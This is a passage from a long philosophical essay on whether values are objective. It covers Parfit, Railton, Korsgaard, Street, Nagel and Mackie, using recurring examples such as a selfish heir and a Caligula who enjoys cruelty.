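Ben will ask how anyone could know that such a desire is mistaken. According to *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit answered that we can see we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we care about it now, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. But nobody disputes that sum, which we can check by counting, while philosophers do dispute claims about reasons, even in the case of agony. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2020) gives the example of a young hiker who jumps between rocks at the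 edge of a cliff and says he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair. Some subjectivists hold that if he really doesn't care, his future suffering gives him no reason to be careful now.

Parfit's defenders can reply that disputes about reasons do not show that nobody knows any. They can also point out that some opponents agree with them about agony. David Sobel, a subjectivist, thinks everybody has a reason now to prevent their own future agony, but he explains this by the principle that if I will have a reason to get something later, I have a reason now to help myself get it. The Tuesday man will desperately want relief on Tuesday, so by this principle he already has a reason on Monday to choose the Wednesday operation.

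Shemmer thinks Sobel has assumed what he needed to prove, that future concerns count now in the same way as present ones. He adds that this principle would give a scholar who knew he would one day care only about money a reason to start working towards his fortune now, even though it doesn't yet attract him.

If Sobel is right despite these objections, Ben can criticise both the Tuesday man and the man who wants pain without becoming a realist. But Sobel's principle transfers reasons only within one person's life, so it gives nobody a reason to mind someone else's agony. Parfit came to think that we can have such a reason whatever we care about. That claim is much harder to explain by a person's own desires, but it is the one that someone like the heir is most likely to deny.

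### What a better-informed heir would want

Ben might try to criticise ends without claiming to see reasons directly, by asking what a person would want if he knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit found this test unsatisfactory. Suppose a man who knows the facts and thinks clearly still prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and owns a machine that could destroy the world. By this test, he has most reason to switch it on. We could say that nobody who wanted this would be thinking clearly, but if we made that true by definition, we would have to decide beforehand which desires are irrational. Or we could predict that clear-headed people wouldn't want it, but Parfit thought this hard to know.

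Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, used a similar test for the narrower purpose of saying what is good for a person. He accepted Ben's view that people's reasons depend on their ends. He asked us to imagine a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes about means. Something is good for A if A+ would want himself to want it, supposing he had to take A's place.

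Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than for himself because their needs differ. Lonnie-Plus, for instance, has no use for more information.

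The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, which Lonnie-Plus knows, not because Lonnie-Plus favours them. Railton compares this to the decay of uranium. If the objective chance of a certain rate of decay is one in five, a fully informed physicist will assign it that probability, but the physicist's opinion does not determine the chance.

On this view, values are more like priors than Hume allowed. Daniel's preference for friendship over fame can be a better or worse estimate of what is good for him, and experience can correct it. Railton imagines a second dehydrated traveller, Tad, who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad recovers while Lonnie stays listless, and we can explain the difference by the fact that Tad's wants matched his interests. People who notice such differences may learn what is good for them.

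But Lonnie wanted to feel better all along and was wrong only about how to do so, a kind of mistake Ben already recognised. It is less clear how information could correct an ultimate end. If Daniel-Plus knows everything and still prefers friendship, that may show only what sort of person Daniel is. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also doubts that the account can achieve all its goals.

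Railton could answer that vivid knowledge changes ends as well as means. The heir has never had a close friend, and a version of him who knew exactly what that was like might no longer be content with cards. Railton also thought that people who become convinced that full reflection would not support a desire usually hesitate to act on it. He admitted that this hesitation might be "merely psychological" rather than required by logic, but naturalistic theories of value are built on such psychological facts. So if the heir-plus would still recommend claret and cards, they are what is good for the heir, and Anna is wrong about him.

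The account is less appealing when applied to people who enjoy cruelty. Railton accepted that some people might be "put together" so that they need repulsive things to flourish. He preferred to call such ends morally bad rather than insist, perhaps wishfully, that they could never be good for anyone.

Railton could say this because he gave a separate account of morality. Roughly, an act is morally right if it would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests impartially. The heir ought to have paid for his brother's care because his brother's interests count too, even if paying would have done nothing for the heir. Railton thought such facts help explain history. When a society discounts a group's interests, the group's members may become alienated or rebellious before anyone believes the society is unjust, and their resistance creates pressure for fairer rules. This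 pressure can take a very long time to work, and Railton noted that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years.

The heir can agree with all of this and still ask why he should care. Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it suits him. Railton's version of the knave understands justice, admits he is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton conceded that such a person may have no reason to be just.

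He argued that this doesn't release the knave from his obligations, which he compared to the demands of logic. A man may have contradictory beliefs about two half-forgotten acquaintances. Logically he ought not to hold both beliefs, but he might have no reason to spend weeks searching his memory for the mistake, and nobody concludes from this that the rules of logic are a matter of taste. Likewise, the knave ought to be just, even if he has no reason of his own to be. This position is consistent, but someone who holds it can't tell the heir that he had a reason to pay, as Anna, Parfit and probably most ordinary moralists wanted to do.

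### Standards that come with acting

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that the heir does have such a reason, because anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to it. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what acting is. Her best-known argument, from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), runs roughly as follows:

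1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons and not just impulses.
2. They find reasons in descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, friend or connoisseur. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but someone who had none would have no reason to do anything.
4. People need practical identities because they are reflective creatures, which Korsgaard calls their humanity. So anyone who acts on a reason must value their own humanity.
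5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so a person who values their own humanity must also value the humanity of others.

The heir buys claret because he sees himself as a man who knows his wines. If the argument works, this commits him to valuing his brother as well. He would be wrong about his brother even if he wanted nothing new, because the mistake would already lie in how he treats his own reasons.

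Step 5 is the hardest to accept. The heir can say that his thirst gives him a reason to drink and that his brother's thirst gives his brother one. Korsgaard would reply that he can't hear his brother ask for help and treat the words as mere noise, because understanding them means feeling their claim on him. Most people do feel that claim, but a con artist can understand a plea without feeling it and use the plea to choose his victim.

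Even if step 5 holds, it may not yield all of morality. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) considers a version of the theory that tries to justify requirements not to interfere with other people's use of their rational agency. Such requirements would forbid the heir to lock his brother up, but they would not obviously require him to pay for a nurse, even though he promised to.

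In later work, Korsgaard relied on the idea that the function of action is to make the person a unified agent rather than a heap of competing impulses. A house is for shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is bad as a house, and it would be odd to ask why houses should keep out rain. She thinks an action that fails to unify the person is likewise bad as an action.

The philosopher David Enoch replied in 2006 that a person could be indifferent to the standards of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", who lacks whatever features make someone an agent but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that his behaviour falls short of being action, he can reply that he is happy with "shmaction". She would then have to give him a reason to be an agent, which the standards of agency can't supply. Enoch argues in *Shmagency Revisited* that such standards may be as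 arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. They would matter if we had an independent reason to be agents, much as the rules of chess matter to someone with a reason to play.

Some constitutivists answer that agency isn't optional in the way chess is. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which only agends do. This makes it hard to see who could raise the objection, but it doesn't show that the standards have authority. A prisoner who can't leave a card game may still have no reason to play it well. *The Shmagency Question* (2015), which defends constitutivism, agrees that inescapability doesn't give the standards their authority and argues that both sides have misunderstood what does.

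A better answer is that "Do I have a reason to do this?" is a question about what to do, and it makes sense only from the point of view of someone who has to act. If so, Enoch has no other point of view from which to ask for a reason to be an agent. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen argues that constitutivists don't need to show that we have such a reason, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even without one. Similarly, a mother has reasons to feed her baby even if she had no particular reason to have one.

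This weakens Enoch's objection considerably, because it no longer seems fair to demand a reason to be an agent. A constitutivist still has to show that the standards of agency create real reasons, not just standards an observer could use to grade what people do.

Korsgaard's talk of functions does bring back the telos in one sense, since on her account action has an end simply because of what it is. Like Aristotle, she uses this end to say that some actions are defective. But the end belongs to an activity rather than a species, so rational Martians would have it too, and an oak would not. A materialist can accept it without treating purposes as basic features of nature, because it exists only where creatures act for reasons.

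This also gives Korsgaard a better answer to McDowell's wolf than Foot had. The wolf can't step back from reasoning as it did from the nature of wolves, because it has to reason to ask why it should hunt. But the bare idea of acting for reasons has very little content compared with the wolves' way of life. The less a standard depends on any particular kind of creature, the harder it is to derive the value of friendship, understanding or caring for a sick brother from it.

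### Right by one's own lights

Sharon Street, an American philosopher who has also argued from evolution against realism, agrees with Korsgaard that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything. But she thinks almost nothing follows from valuing as such, and she denies that it commits people to morality. In her Humean constructivism, a claim about someone's reasons is true if it follows from that person's own practical point of view, meaning what they value together with the facts.

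People can still be badly wrong about their values. If the heir prides himself on being a man of his word, his own outlook implies that he ought to pay for his brother's care, whether or not he realizes it. Street also thinks some standards come with valuing itself. Someone who claims his brother's recovery matters more than anything, but sees no reason to do what it requires, doesn't really value it. Beyond such minimal standards, everything depends on the values a person starts with.

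It is difficult to say exactly what follows from an outlook, especially when parts of it conflict. In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) consider Street's explanation too informal. They offer a more precise account of "ought" that keeps the central idea that our practical commitments make "ought" claims true.

A harder problem is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who wants other people to suffer as much as possible, has thought it through, and values nothing else that conflicts with it. On Street's view, he has reason to torture people. She accepts this but thinks it sounds worse than it is because we picture somebody like ourselves. The real Roman emperor had friends, fears and vanities, so he probably had many reasons to stop. A Caligula with no such attachments would be more like an alien, and it is less obvious that he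 must be making a mistake, though we would still have every reason to stop him.

Street treated Parfit's example in the same way in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). Chappell describes her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street asks us to fill in the story and distinguishes two ways of doing so. In one, the man's attitude changes at midnight, so he works against himself. On Monday he makes sure the operation will go ahead on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he does all he can to escape it. It is almost as if one person were imposing pain on another, and we may be reacting to that rather than to an irrational preference.

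If his attitude stays the same on Tuesdays, he is the character Street calls Indy. Indy becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays, perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history. Like a monk who can walk calmly over hot coals, he feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so his choice of the Tuesday operation no longer looks mad.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. He sensibly prefers to have his pain on Tuesdays because it feels different then. Parfit had already ruled out a case like Indy's by stipulating that the man in his own example minds pain on Tuesdays in the normal way.

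Chappell therefore proposes a cleaner test, using a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will first make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the suffering. If Indy is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he must choose the intense suffering, and then he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering instead, he was never indifferent.

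This is a strong objection to Street's claim that the Tuesday man stops looking irrational once we imagine him properly. It does not refute her theory, because she can still say that a man who chose the intense suffering would be very strange but not mistaken. But then she has to ask us to give up the intuition that he is irrational, which she had first offered to explain away.

Street can also say that such people hardly ever exist. Shemmer, also a subjectivist, argues that people often misjudge what they care about. The young hiker who shrugs at the thought of a wheelchair probably does care, and would be wise to adopt a settled policy of looking after his future. This is good advice for the hiker, but it doesn't apply to Caligula, who by hypothesis has made no mistake about what he wants.

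### What could anyone tell Caligula?

Suppose Caligula knows all the facts, reasons perfectly about means, and wants only to make other people suffer. The question for each of the four philosophers is whether Caligula has any reason to let his prisoners go.

| | Does Caligula have a reason to stop? | Is he making a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit (later view) | Yes, because his victims are in agony | Yes, he fails to respond to that reason |
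| Railton | Perhaps not, but morally he ought to stop | Not necessarily about his own good |
| Korsgaard | Yes, because he values his own humanity | Yes, his own reasoning commits him to valuing theirs |
| Street | No, if nothing he values counts against torture | No |

Korsgaard makes the most ambitious claim, that Caligula is wrong by standards he can't help using. In effect, she denies that he is consistent. But she needs step 5 for this, and Caligula has already thought a good deal about his victims' humanity. He tortures people rather than stones because people have purposes he can frustrate. It is hard to find a contradiction in his valuing his own purposes while enjoying the ruin of theirs.

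For Parfit, the prisoners' agony gives Caligula a reason to stop, whatever Caligula's own outlook contains, and Caligula fails to see it. Most people want to say this about him, and it doesn't depend on any claim about human nature. But if Caligula says that he sees no such reason, Parfit can only ask him to look again. Finnis was in the same position with the thoughtful person who couldn't see the point of friendship.

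Railton asked whether morality would really mean more to us if someone could prove that even a person with thoroughly repugnant ends would advance them by behaving well. It probably wouldn't. But Parfit and Korsgaard wanted to show that Caligula's ends were mistaken, not that kindness would help him achieve them, and Railton's question gives us no reason to abandon that aim.

Ben's view is closest to Street's. He can help overthrow Caligula because he cares about the prisoners. If he adopts Railton's account of morality, he can also say that Caligula ought to have released them, but not that Caligula had a reason to do so.

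## Does the evolution of our values count against objective value, or against materialism?

Parfit thought that people can simply see that the prisoners' agony gives Caligula a reason to stop. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asked how creatures with our evolutionary history could have come to see such a thing. She was arguing against anyone who thinks some truths about value are independent of all our attitudes, including Parfit and, it seems, Anna.

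### Street's dilemma

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have thought the opposite, but a creature that took danger as a reason to come closer, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

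Street thinks people inherit tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. These tendencies are simpler than moral opinions, which she thinks people develop from them with the help of culture and reflection. If humans had evolved like the social insects, they might have thought their own survival good only when it helped the community.

She then asks realists how this influence is related to the truths they believe in. If they answer that there is no relation, then selection pushed our ancestors' values about as wind and tides push a boat whose owner hopes to reach Bermuda, and the boat could get there only by luck. Suppose selection settled each of twenty yes-or-no questions about value without regard to the right answer. The chance of getting at least fifteen right would be about 2%. The real odds may be worse, since the possible values include strange ones, such as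 the view that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

A realist may reply that people can correct their inherited values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But people can test a value only against their other values, as Simplicio and Sophisticus did when they argued about punishment. If most of the values they started with were mistaken, so are the ones they use to make corrections.

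The realist could instead answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise true values. Street calls this the tracking account. Parfit suggested something like it to her, comparing our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. This is a claim about why some of our ancestors had more descendants than others, so it has to compete with other scientific explanations. Street's rival explanation, the adaptive link account, is that valuing works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. It links a situation to a response that helped our ancestors reproduce. On this account, parents who felt that they ought to feed their children fed them, and so had more surviving children, whether or not they really ought to have fed them.

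The adaptive link account is simpler, since it doesn't involve independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is hard to say how failing to notice a moral truth would harm someone in the way that failing to notice a predator can. And it explains values that many realists think are mistaken. People tend to feel that outsiders deserve less than members of their own group, and this feeling would have steered help towards relatives and those likely to return it. A realist who thinks the feeling is wrong can't explain it by saying that our ancestors had noticed a truth.

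Street, a constructivist, concludes that attitudes came first and that truths about value depend on them. If so, it is no coincidence that people think broken bones are bad and that they are bad.

She admits that her evolutionary story is partly speculation. Doubting it may not help realists much, though, because she thinks any good explanation of our values that doesn't appeal to their truth would raise the same problem. If upbringing explains why the heir's neighbours admire honesty, we can ask whether upbringing tends to lead people to true values.

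### Can realists explain the match?

Thomas Nagel is a realist about value. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he sketched a modest defence of tracking, on which selection did not need to favour moral knowledge as such. It favoured the useful abilities to learn from experience, notice inconsistencies and understand other minds. Someone with these abilities who knows that her own pain is bad can work out that other people's pain counts too, much as people discovered the laws of physics with abilities that had evolved for humbler purposes.

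Street had already considered the idea that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability. She thought such a specialised skill was unlikely to arise by accident. If it grew out of a simpler ability to recognise value, realists would have to explain that simpler ability. Nagel came to agree that his sketch fails at this point. It assumes that our dislike of pain reveals that pain is bad, but selection favoured pain only because it kept animals away from injury. Pain would have done that just as well if it had been good or neutral.

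Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, offers realists a way to explain the match without tracking:

1. Selection made people enjoy things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as nourishing food and the welfare of their children.
2. People tend to value what they enjoy.
3. Pleasure is usually good for the person who has it.
4. So people tend to value things that really are good for them.

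On this account, selection made food pleasant, which both made food good for people and led them to value it. Selection didn't make pleasure itself good. The odds in the example of the twenty questions no longer apply, because they depend on each answer being a separate matter of luck. Here a single truth about pleasure makes many answers right together. The philosopher David Enoch has made a similar argument from the claim that survival is good.

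Step 3 could be false. But then, whatever the truth about evolution, we would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that army cooks have reason to make the food tasty. A great many of our other beliefs about value would be wrong too. Skarsaune concludes that realists needn't be embarrassed to admit that if pleasure isn't good, people are badly mistaken.

Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation nobody minded would hardly be pain, so pain is bad partly because of an attitude, which realists deny. Skarsaune replies that realists don't deny this. Parfit and Nagel accept that pain involves dislike or aversion, and claim only that its badness doesn't depend on anyone's *judging* it to be bad. This seems right, because a man in agony who sincerely says that agony doesn't matter could still be mistaken, even though he wouldn't be in agony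 if he didn't mind it.

So evolution and realism can fit together. But Skarsaune's argument assumes step 3, which selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. Step 3 is also about pleasure being good for the person who has it, so it helps justify the heir's claret but doesn't show that his brother's suffering gives him a reason to pay for a nurse. For values that don't come from pleasure and pain, such as returning favours, Skarsaune says only that selection's influence is weaker, because people manage to reject them. Christian ethics, for instance, rejects repaying harm with harm, but the fact that people can reject a value doesn't show whether they should.

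### Reasons for belief

People's habits of belief have an evolutionary history too. Many philosophers have therefore objected that if Street's argument rules out independent reasons for action, it also rules out independent reasons for belief, including reasons to believe in evolution. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, describes this objection and Street's later comments on it.

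Street's argument still lets her accept ordinary facts, including the fact that species evolved. Noticing cliffs helped our ancestors because the cliffs were really there, so the tracking account is the better explanation in this case. But the claim that fossils are a *reason* to believe in evolution is a claim about what people ought to think, and selection need not have tracked truths of that kind.

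Street accepted this consequence. She argued that reasons for belief also depend on our attitudes. In her example, a man agrees that the lack of water on the moon makes intelligent life there unlikely, but says the moon is inhabited anyway because he treats only amusing considerations as reasons for belief. Street thinks he doesn't believe what he says, since part of believing something is treating the evidence as a reason for or against it. If so, having beliefs commits us to following the evidence, much as acting commits us to Korsgaard's standards.

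According to the handout, this argument has a gap. The man may have no real beliefs about the moon, but he can still have a belief about the rule. He might weigh the evidence for and against the rule in the ordinary way and conclude, wrongly, that it is false. In that case, people can be mistaken about the rule, and Street hasn't shown that the rule depends on their attitudes.

If reasons for belief do depend on attitudes, Street can't tell realists that they have reason to accept her conclusion whatever their attitudes are. This matters little in practice, because nearly all of them care about evidence. But the objection makes her view harder to accept, since people who would say that the value of claret depends on us may not want to say the same about our reasons to accept a proof.

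Nagel argues that we can't justify our trust in reason by saying that evolution made it reliable, because we would be using reason to reach that conclusion, so we have to rely on logic directly. But he doesn't think the same argument defends realism about value. He allows that a person could coherently trust logic and science while regarding all objective value as an illusion.

### Nagel turns the argument round

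Nagel agrees with Street that realism about value and a Darwinian account of moral judgement can't both be true. Street gives up realism, but Nagel finds it impossible to believe that pain is merely something people hate, and concludes that "something is missing from Darwinism".

The argument is equally valid whether it starts from realism and rejects the selection account of moral judgement, or the reverse. The probabilities of two incompatible claims can't add up to more than 100%, so someone who is 80% sure of realism and 95% sure that selection accounts for moral judgement must lower at least one of these figures, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

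Nagel accepts that living things have evolved and that natural selection explains many of the details. But he doubts that physics and chance can explain why living, conscious and reasoning creatures ever existed for selection to work on. As an atheist, he doesn't want to bring in a designer, so he suggests that nature may contain purposive laws alongside the familiar ones.

Such a law would work only if ordinary physics allowed a given state of the world to lead to any of several others, each with some probability. The purposive law would then make some of these next states more likely than physics alone does, because they lie on the way to a particular outcome.

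Suppose a mixture of chemicals has four equally likely next states, one of which is a step towards the first molecule that can copy itself. A purposive law might raise the probability of that step from 25% to 40%. If reaching the molecule takes ten such steps in a row, the chance of completing them rises from about one in a million to about one in 9,500.

These figures are invented, but they show what the law would have to predict. Some chemical changes would happen more often than physics allows, and the excess would depend on where the changes lead. Two changes with the same immediate physical features would have different probabilities if only one of them led towards life. Such a law would also answer the medieval puzzle of how an end that doesn't exist yet can affect the present. The law would connect present states with later ones, so the future end wouldn't have to act backwards in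 time.

The law also has to specify which outcomes count as ends. Nagel takes this problem from the philosopher Roger White, who argued that blind forces could be biased towards anything, so a bias alone doesn't make life any more likely than some other result. Nagel answers that the ends must have value. Some laws would be "biased toward the marvelous", and life would exist partly because value can't exist without it.

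### Is intuition enough?

Reviewers objected first to the evidence. In The Nation's *Do You Only Have a Brain?*, the philosophers Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg pointed out that the earth once seemed obviously flat, and they saw no reason for a philosopher's confidence in his moral opinions to worry biologists. They also denied that common sense is on Nagel's side, since many people are relativists at least some of the time. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind and Cosmos* noted how controversial moral realism is. The book's subtitle calls the materialist neo-Darwinian view "almost certainly false", and the reviewer suggested "might possibly be false" instead.

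Nagel replies that people's ability to make value judgements is one of the facts a theory of human beings has to explain, so it matters what those judgements really are. He concedes that readers who don't already accept realism will find it even less plausible once they see what he thinks follows from it.

Nagel's inference requires him to reject the claim that selection and other ordinary causes fully explain moral judgement. Leiter and Weisberg would be plainly right if he were setting his intuitions against the evidence that species evolved, but biologists have much less evidence for the claim about moral judgement, and Street herself called her version speculative. This helps Nagel less than it seems to, because if the Darwinian account of moral judgement is doubtful, a realist can dispute it without revising the laws of nature.

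### What would the new laws explain?

Nagel also holds that a real explanation must show that what it explains was likely, so he isn't satisfied with a history in which creatures who recognise value appear by accident. Leiter and Weisberg reply that about 1% of children born to women over forty have Down syndrome. They think this explains why a particular child has it, although nobody could have predicted that. Elliott Sober, quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Thomas Nagel Is Praised by Creationists*, says "I don't buy that" about the idea that life and consciousness must have been highly probable.

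Feser (2012) thinks such critics miss the point, which on a charitable reading isn't about mere improbability. Lott (2014), in *Explaining Value*, describes an example of Nagel's in which someone types 3 + 5 into a pocket calculator and sees an 8. The movements of electrons explain why that shape appeared on the screen. But to explain why the calculator gave the *right answer*, we have to mention the rule it follows and the designer who built it to follow that rule. Nagel wants the same kind of explanation for why evolution produced creatures who get some things right about value.

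This is a better argument than one from improbability, but the calculator had a designer, and Nagel wants to do without one. He also doesn't say how much his laws would change any probability, or exactly which outcomes they favour. Evolution has produced too much suffering for him to say that nature tends towards the good, so he suggests a tendency towards many varied and complex forms, which almost any history of life would fit. Leiter and Weisberg add that chemists and developmental biologists already study how complex order arises from simple processes, and that Nagel never explains what is wrong with their work. *Tom Nagel’s antievolution book gets thrice pummeled* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) quotes Sober, who doesn't see how a "causally inexplicable teleology" could repair whatever defects science has.

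Even a clear law of this sort might not solve the problem Street raised, because a tendency to produce creatures with values would not make those values correct. To rule out a coincidence, nature would need a tendency to produce creatures who judge value *accurately*. Nagel admits that his positive alternative remains mysterious, and he offers it as a possibility, not as something he believes.

Lott thinks a realist about value can accept Darwin's account of how human beings came to exist and still deny that it tells us everything about what they are doing when they judge that a promise matters. The account of our origins and the account of our judgments may not combine into one. Nagel finds this pluralism hard to accept because he wants a single explanation that covers everything. Lott is also drawn to such an explanation, but suggests that there may not be one.

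None of this proves materialism. *Tilting Against Naïve Materialism*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that H. Allen Orr, who was generally critical of Nagel's book, agreed that materialism isn't a final, unassailable view. But doubting materialism for Nagel's reasons does not establish a human telos, because the laws he proposes would favour life and value in general, including what is good for other species, such as mosquitoes.

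### Does a telos escape the dilemma?

Anna can reply to Street without relying on Nagel's laws. She thinks what is good for a creature depends on its nature, and she can agree that selection shaped human nature. Humans grow up slowly and need one another, and the same history that made them this way made most of them fond of company. If friendship is good for animals of this kind, it is no coincidence that they tend to think so. This resembles Skarsaune's argument, but it relies on needs instead of pleasures, so it could apply even to an heir who never missed having friends. Lott points out that Thompson's life forms are compatible with a Darwinian history.

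Street answers views of this kind by separating two claims. The first, that friendship meets a human need, is about nature, and people may well have evolved to notice such things. The second is that being good *consists in* meeting such needs. To defend the second claim, Anna has to consult her convictions about which lives go well, and selection influenced those convictions. If that influence had nothing to do with what goodness consists in, she could be right only by luck. Knowing what goodness consists in probably would not have helped anyone to raise more children. A telos can therefore explain why people's values fit their needs, but not how people know that their needs are the right standard. Anna already needed that extra premise when the heir asked why he should care about being a good specimen.

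Anna could avoid this problem by counting what people care about as part of their nature, so that the human good would change if human concerns did. Street does not object to such views, which she classes as antirealist. If only the heir's own concerns count, Anna has adopted Ben's view. If human concerns in general count, she can still say that the heir is wrong, because most people care about friends and sick brothers. But he can ask why other people's concerns should decide what is good for him. She also could no longer say that morality is independent of what anyone thinks or wants.

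On both versions, the human good also depends on which ancestors we happened to have. Street, like Levy, uses the example of lions. If the good simply follows a creature's evolved nature, and humans had evolved more like lions, killing other men's children might have been part of a good life for men. Anna can probably accept that beings descended from social insects would have a different good from ours, but she won't want to accept that killing children could be good for lion-like men. She could argue, as Foot's defenders do about aggressive men, that creatures who reason would recognise a reason to spare the children. But then the standard comes from good reasoning, and Street can ask how their reasoning, or ours, came to be reliable.

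Aquinas has an answer that Anna can't use unless she accepts a designer. If God gave human beings their nature and inclined them towards what is good for it, their beliefs about value fit the truth because God arranged it. Nagel notes that a theist can hold that God did this through the natural order, without intervening later. But this answer also has to account for inclinations that Aquinas would call corrupt. Selection explains quite easily why people care less about outsiders, while a theist who thinks they are wrong to do so has to explain why God let that tendency become so strong.

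## Does denying a natural purpose lead to nihilism, relativism or subjectivism?

Suppose no argument for a human telos succeeds. Critics of materialism often warn that morality will then collapse. They may mean that denying a natural human purpose logically leads to nihilism, relativism or subjectivism, or that people who stop believing in such a purpose will stop caring about right and wrong. Either claim could be true without the other. Ben's view might commit him to nihilism even though he keeps his promises out of habit. Or he might have good reasons to keep them but lose interest in morality because he has misunderstood what his view implies.

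### Mackie's error theory

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted the bleak conclusion. His book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the sentence "There are no objective values." His argument for error theory has three steps:

1. When people call an action wrong, they mean that there is a reason not to do it, whatever anyone wants.
2. Nothing in the world has that kind of authority.
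3. So every claim that an action is wrong is false.

Mackie gave two main arguments for step 2. One starts from the differences between societies' moral codes. He knew that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists also disagree. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, whereas people's moral views seem to follow their ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the other way round. If so, we can explain moral opinions without supposing that anybody has perceived a moral truth. Aquinas would reply that everyone shares the most general principles and applies them in different circumstances. Mackie answered that people usually condemn an action because it repels them, not because they have derived its wrongness from a principle. His explanation fits marriage customs well but is less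 convincing for the belief that agony is bad, because hardly any society has thought agony good in itself.

Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". The brother's illness would have to include a demand for help that applied to the heir even if he didn't care. It would also be hard to explain how this demand was connected to ordinary facts, such as the brother's fever, or how anyone could detect it. Korsgaard replied that the world is full of things that can tell us what to do, namely other people and animals. She is right that demands are familiar, but Mackie could still ask why the brother's demand should bind an heir who doesn't care about it.

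The argument from disagreement doesn't depend on materialism, so someone who believes in God or an immaterial soul could accept it. The argument from strangeness depends more on materialism, since a built-in demand seems strangest in a world that contains only what physics describes. Mackie later conceded, in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), that if objective values existed, they would be some evidence for a god who had made them.

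But Mackie didn't think a human telos would help. If the goal of human life is whatever people actually pursue, it varies from person to person and has no authority over anyone. If it is what they ought to pursue, it is one more claim to objective authority, and step 2 applies to it too. The heir raises a similar problem when he asks why he should care about being a good specimen.

So the critics can't infer nihilism from the absence of a telos alone. They also need step 1 and the claim that only a telos could supply the authority it describes. Neither follows from materialism. Parfit accepted something like step 1 but thought that reasons could have this authority without a telos. Enoch, who agrees with Parfit about this, calls error theorists his "kindred spirits" because they share his view of what morality would require and deny only that anything meets those requirements.

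Ben would do better to question step 1. Most people once assumed that a solid table has no gaps in it. When physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, people kept calling them solid, and they were right to, because the word had never depended on that assumption. But when people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there had never been any witches. Mackie thought that "wrong" is like "witch", while Ben can say that it is like "solid". It is hard to know who is right, because ordinary speakers have seldom had to decide whether they would still call anything wrong if they stopped believing in objective authority.

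Error theorists also disagree about what to do with morality. Mackie thought people should keep moral rules as a useful invention. Richard Joyce suggests treating morality as a helpful fiction, while Richard Garner would rather abandon moral language, which he considers deceptive, and rely on compassion and accurate information.

### Rosenberg's nice nihilism

Alex Rosenberg, an American philosopher of science, defends what he calls "nice nihilism" in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011). He holds that physics fixes all the facts and that neither physics nor Darwinian biology leaves any room for purposes. His argument about morality runs roughly like this:

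1. Nearly everyone, in every culture, accepts the same core moral principles.
2. These principles affect survival and reproduction, so natural selection must have shaped them.
3. If the principles are also correct, this is too great a coincidence to leave unexplained.
4. Selection didn't favour them because they are correct, since it has also favoured attitudes such as hostility to outsiders.
5. They aren't correct because selection favoured them, since that would make hostility to outsiders correct too.
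6. So we have no good explanation of the match, and should conclude that the principles aren't correct.

Mackie argues from moral disagreement, whereas Rosenberg argues from agreement. Rosenberg thinks most moral disputes come from different factual beliefs, so even people who committed atrocities often shared our core principles but believed terrible falsehoods about their victims. A nihilist can use either argument but will have trouble relying on both, because if Rosenberg is right, Mackie's first argument is much weaker, and if Mackie is right, Rosenberg's step 1 is doubtful.

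Rosenberg's argument resembles Street's dilemma, but Street concludes that values depend on our attitudes, not that there are none. Facts about evolution alone don't show which conclusion is right. To rule out Street's conclusion, Rosenberg needs something like Mackie's step 1, the claim that a value that depended on attitudes wouldn't be a real value.

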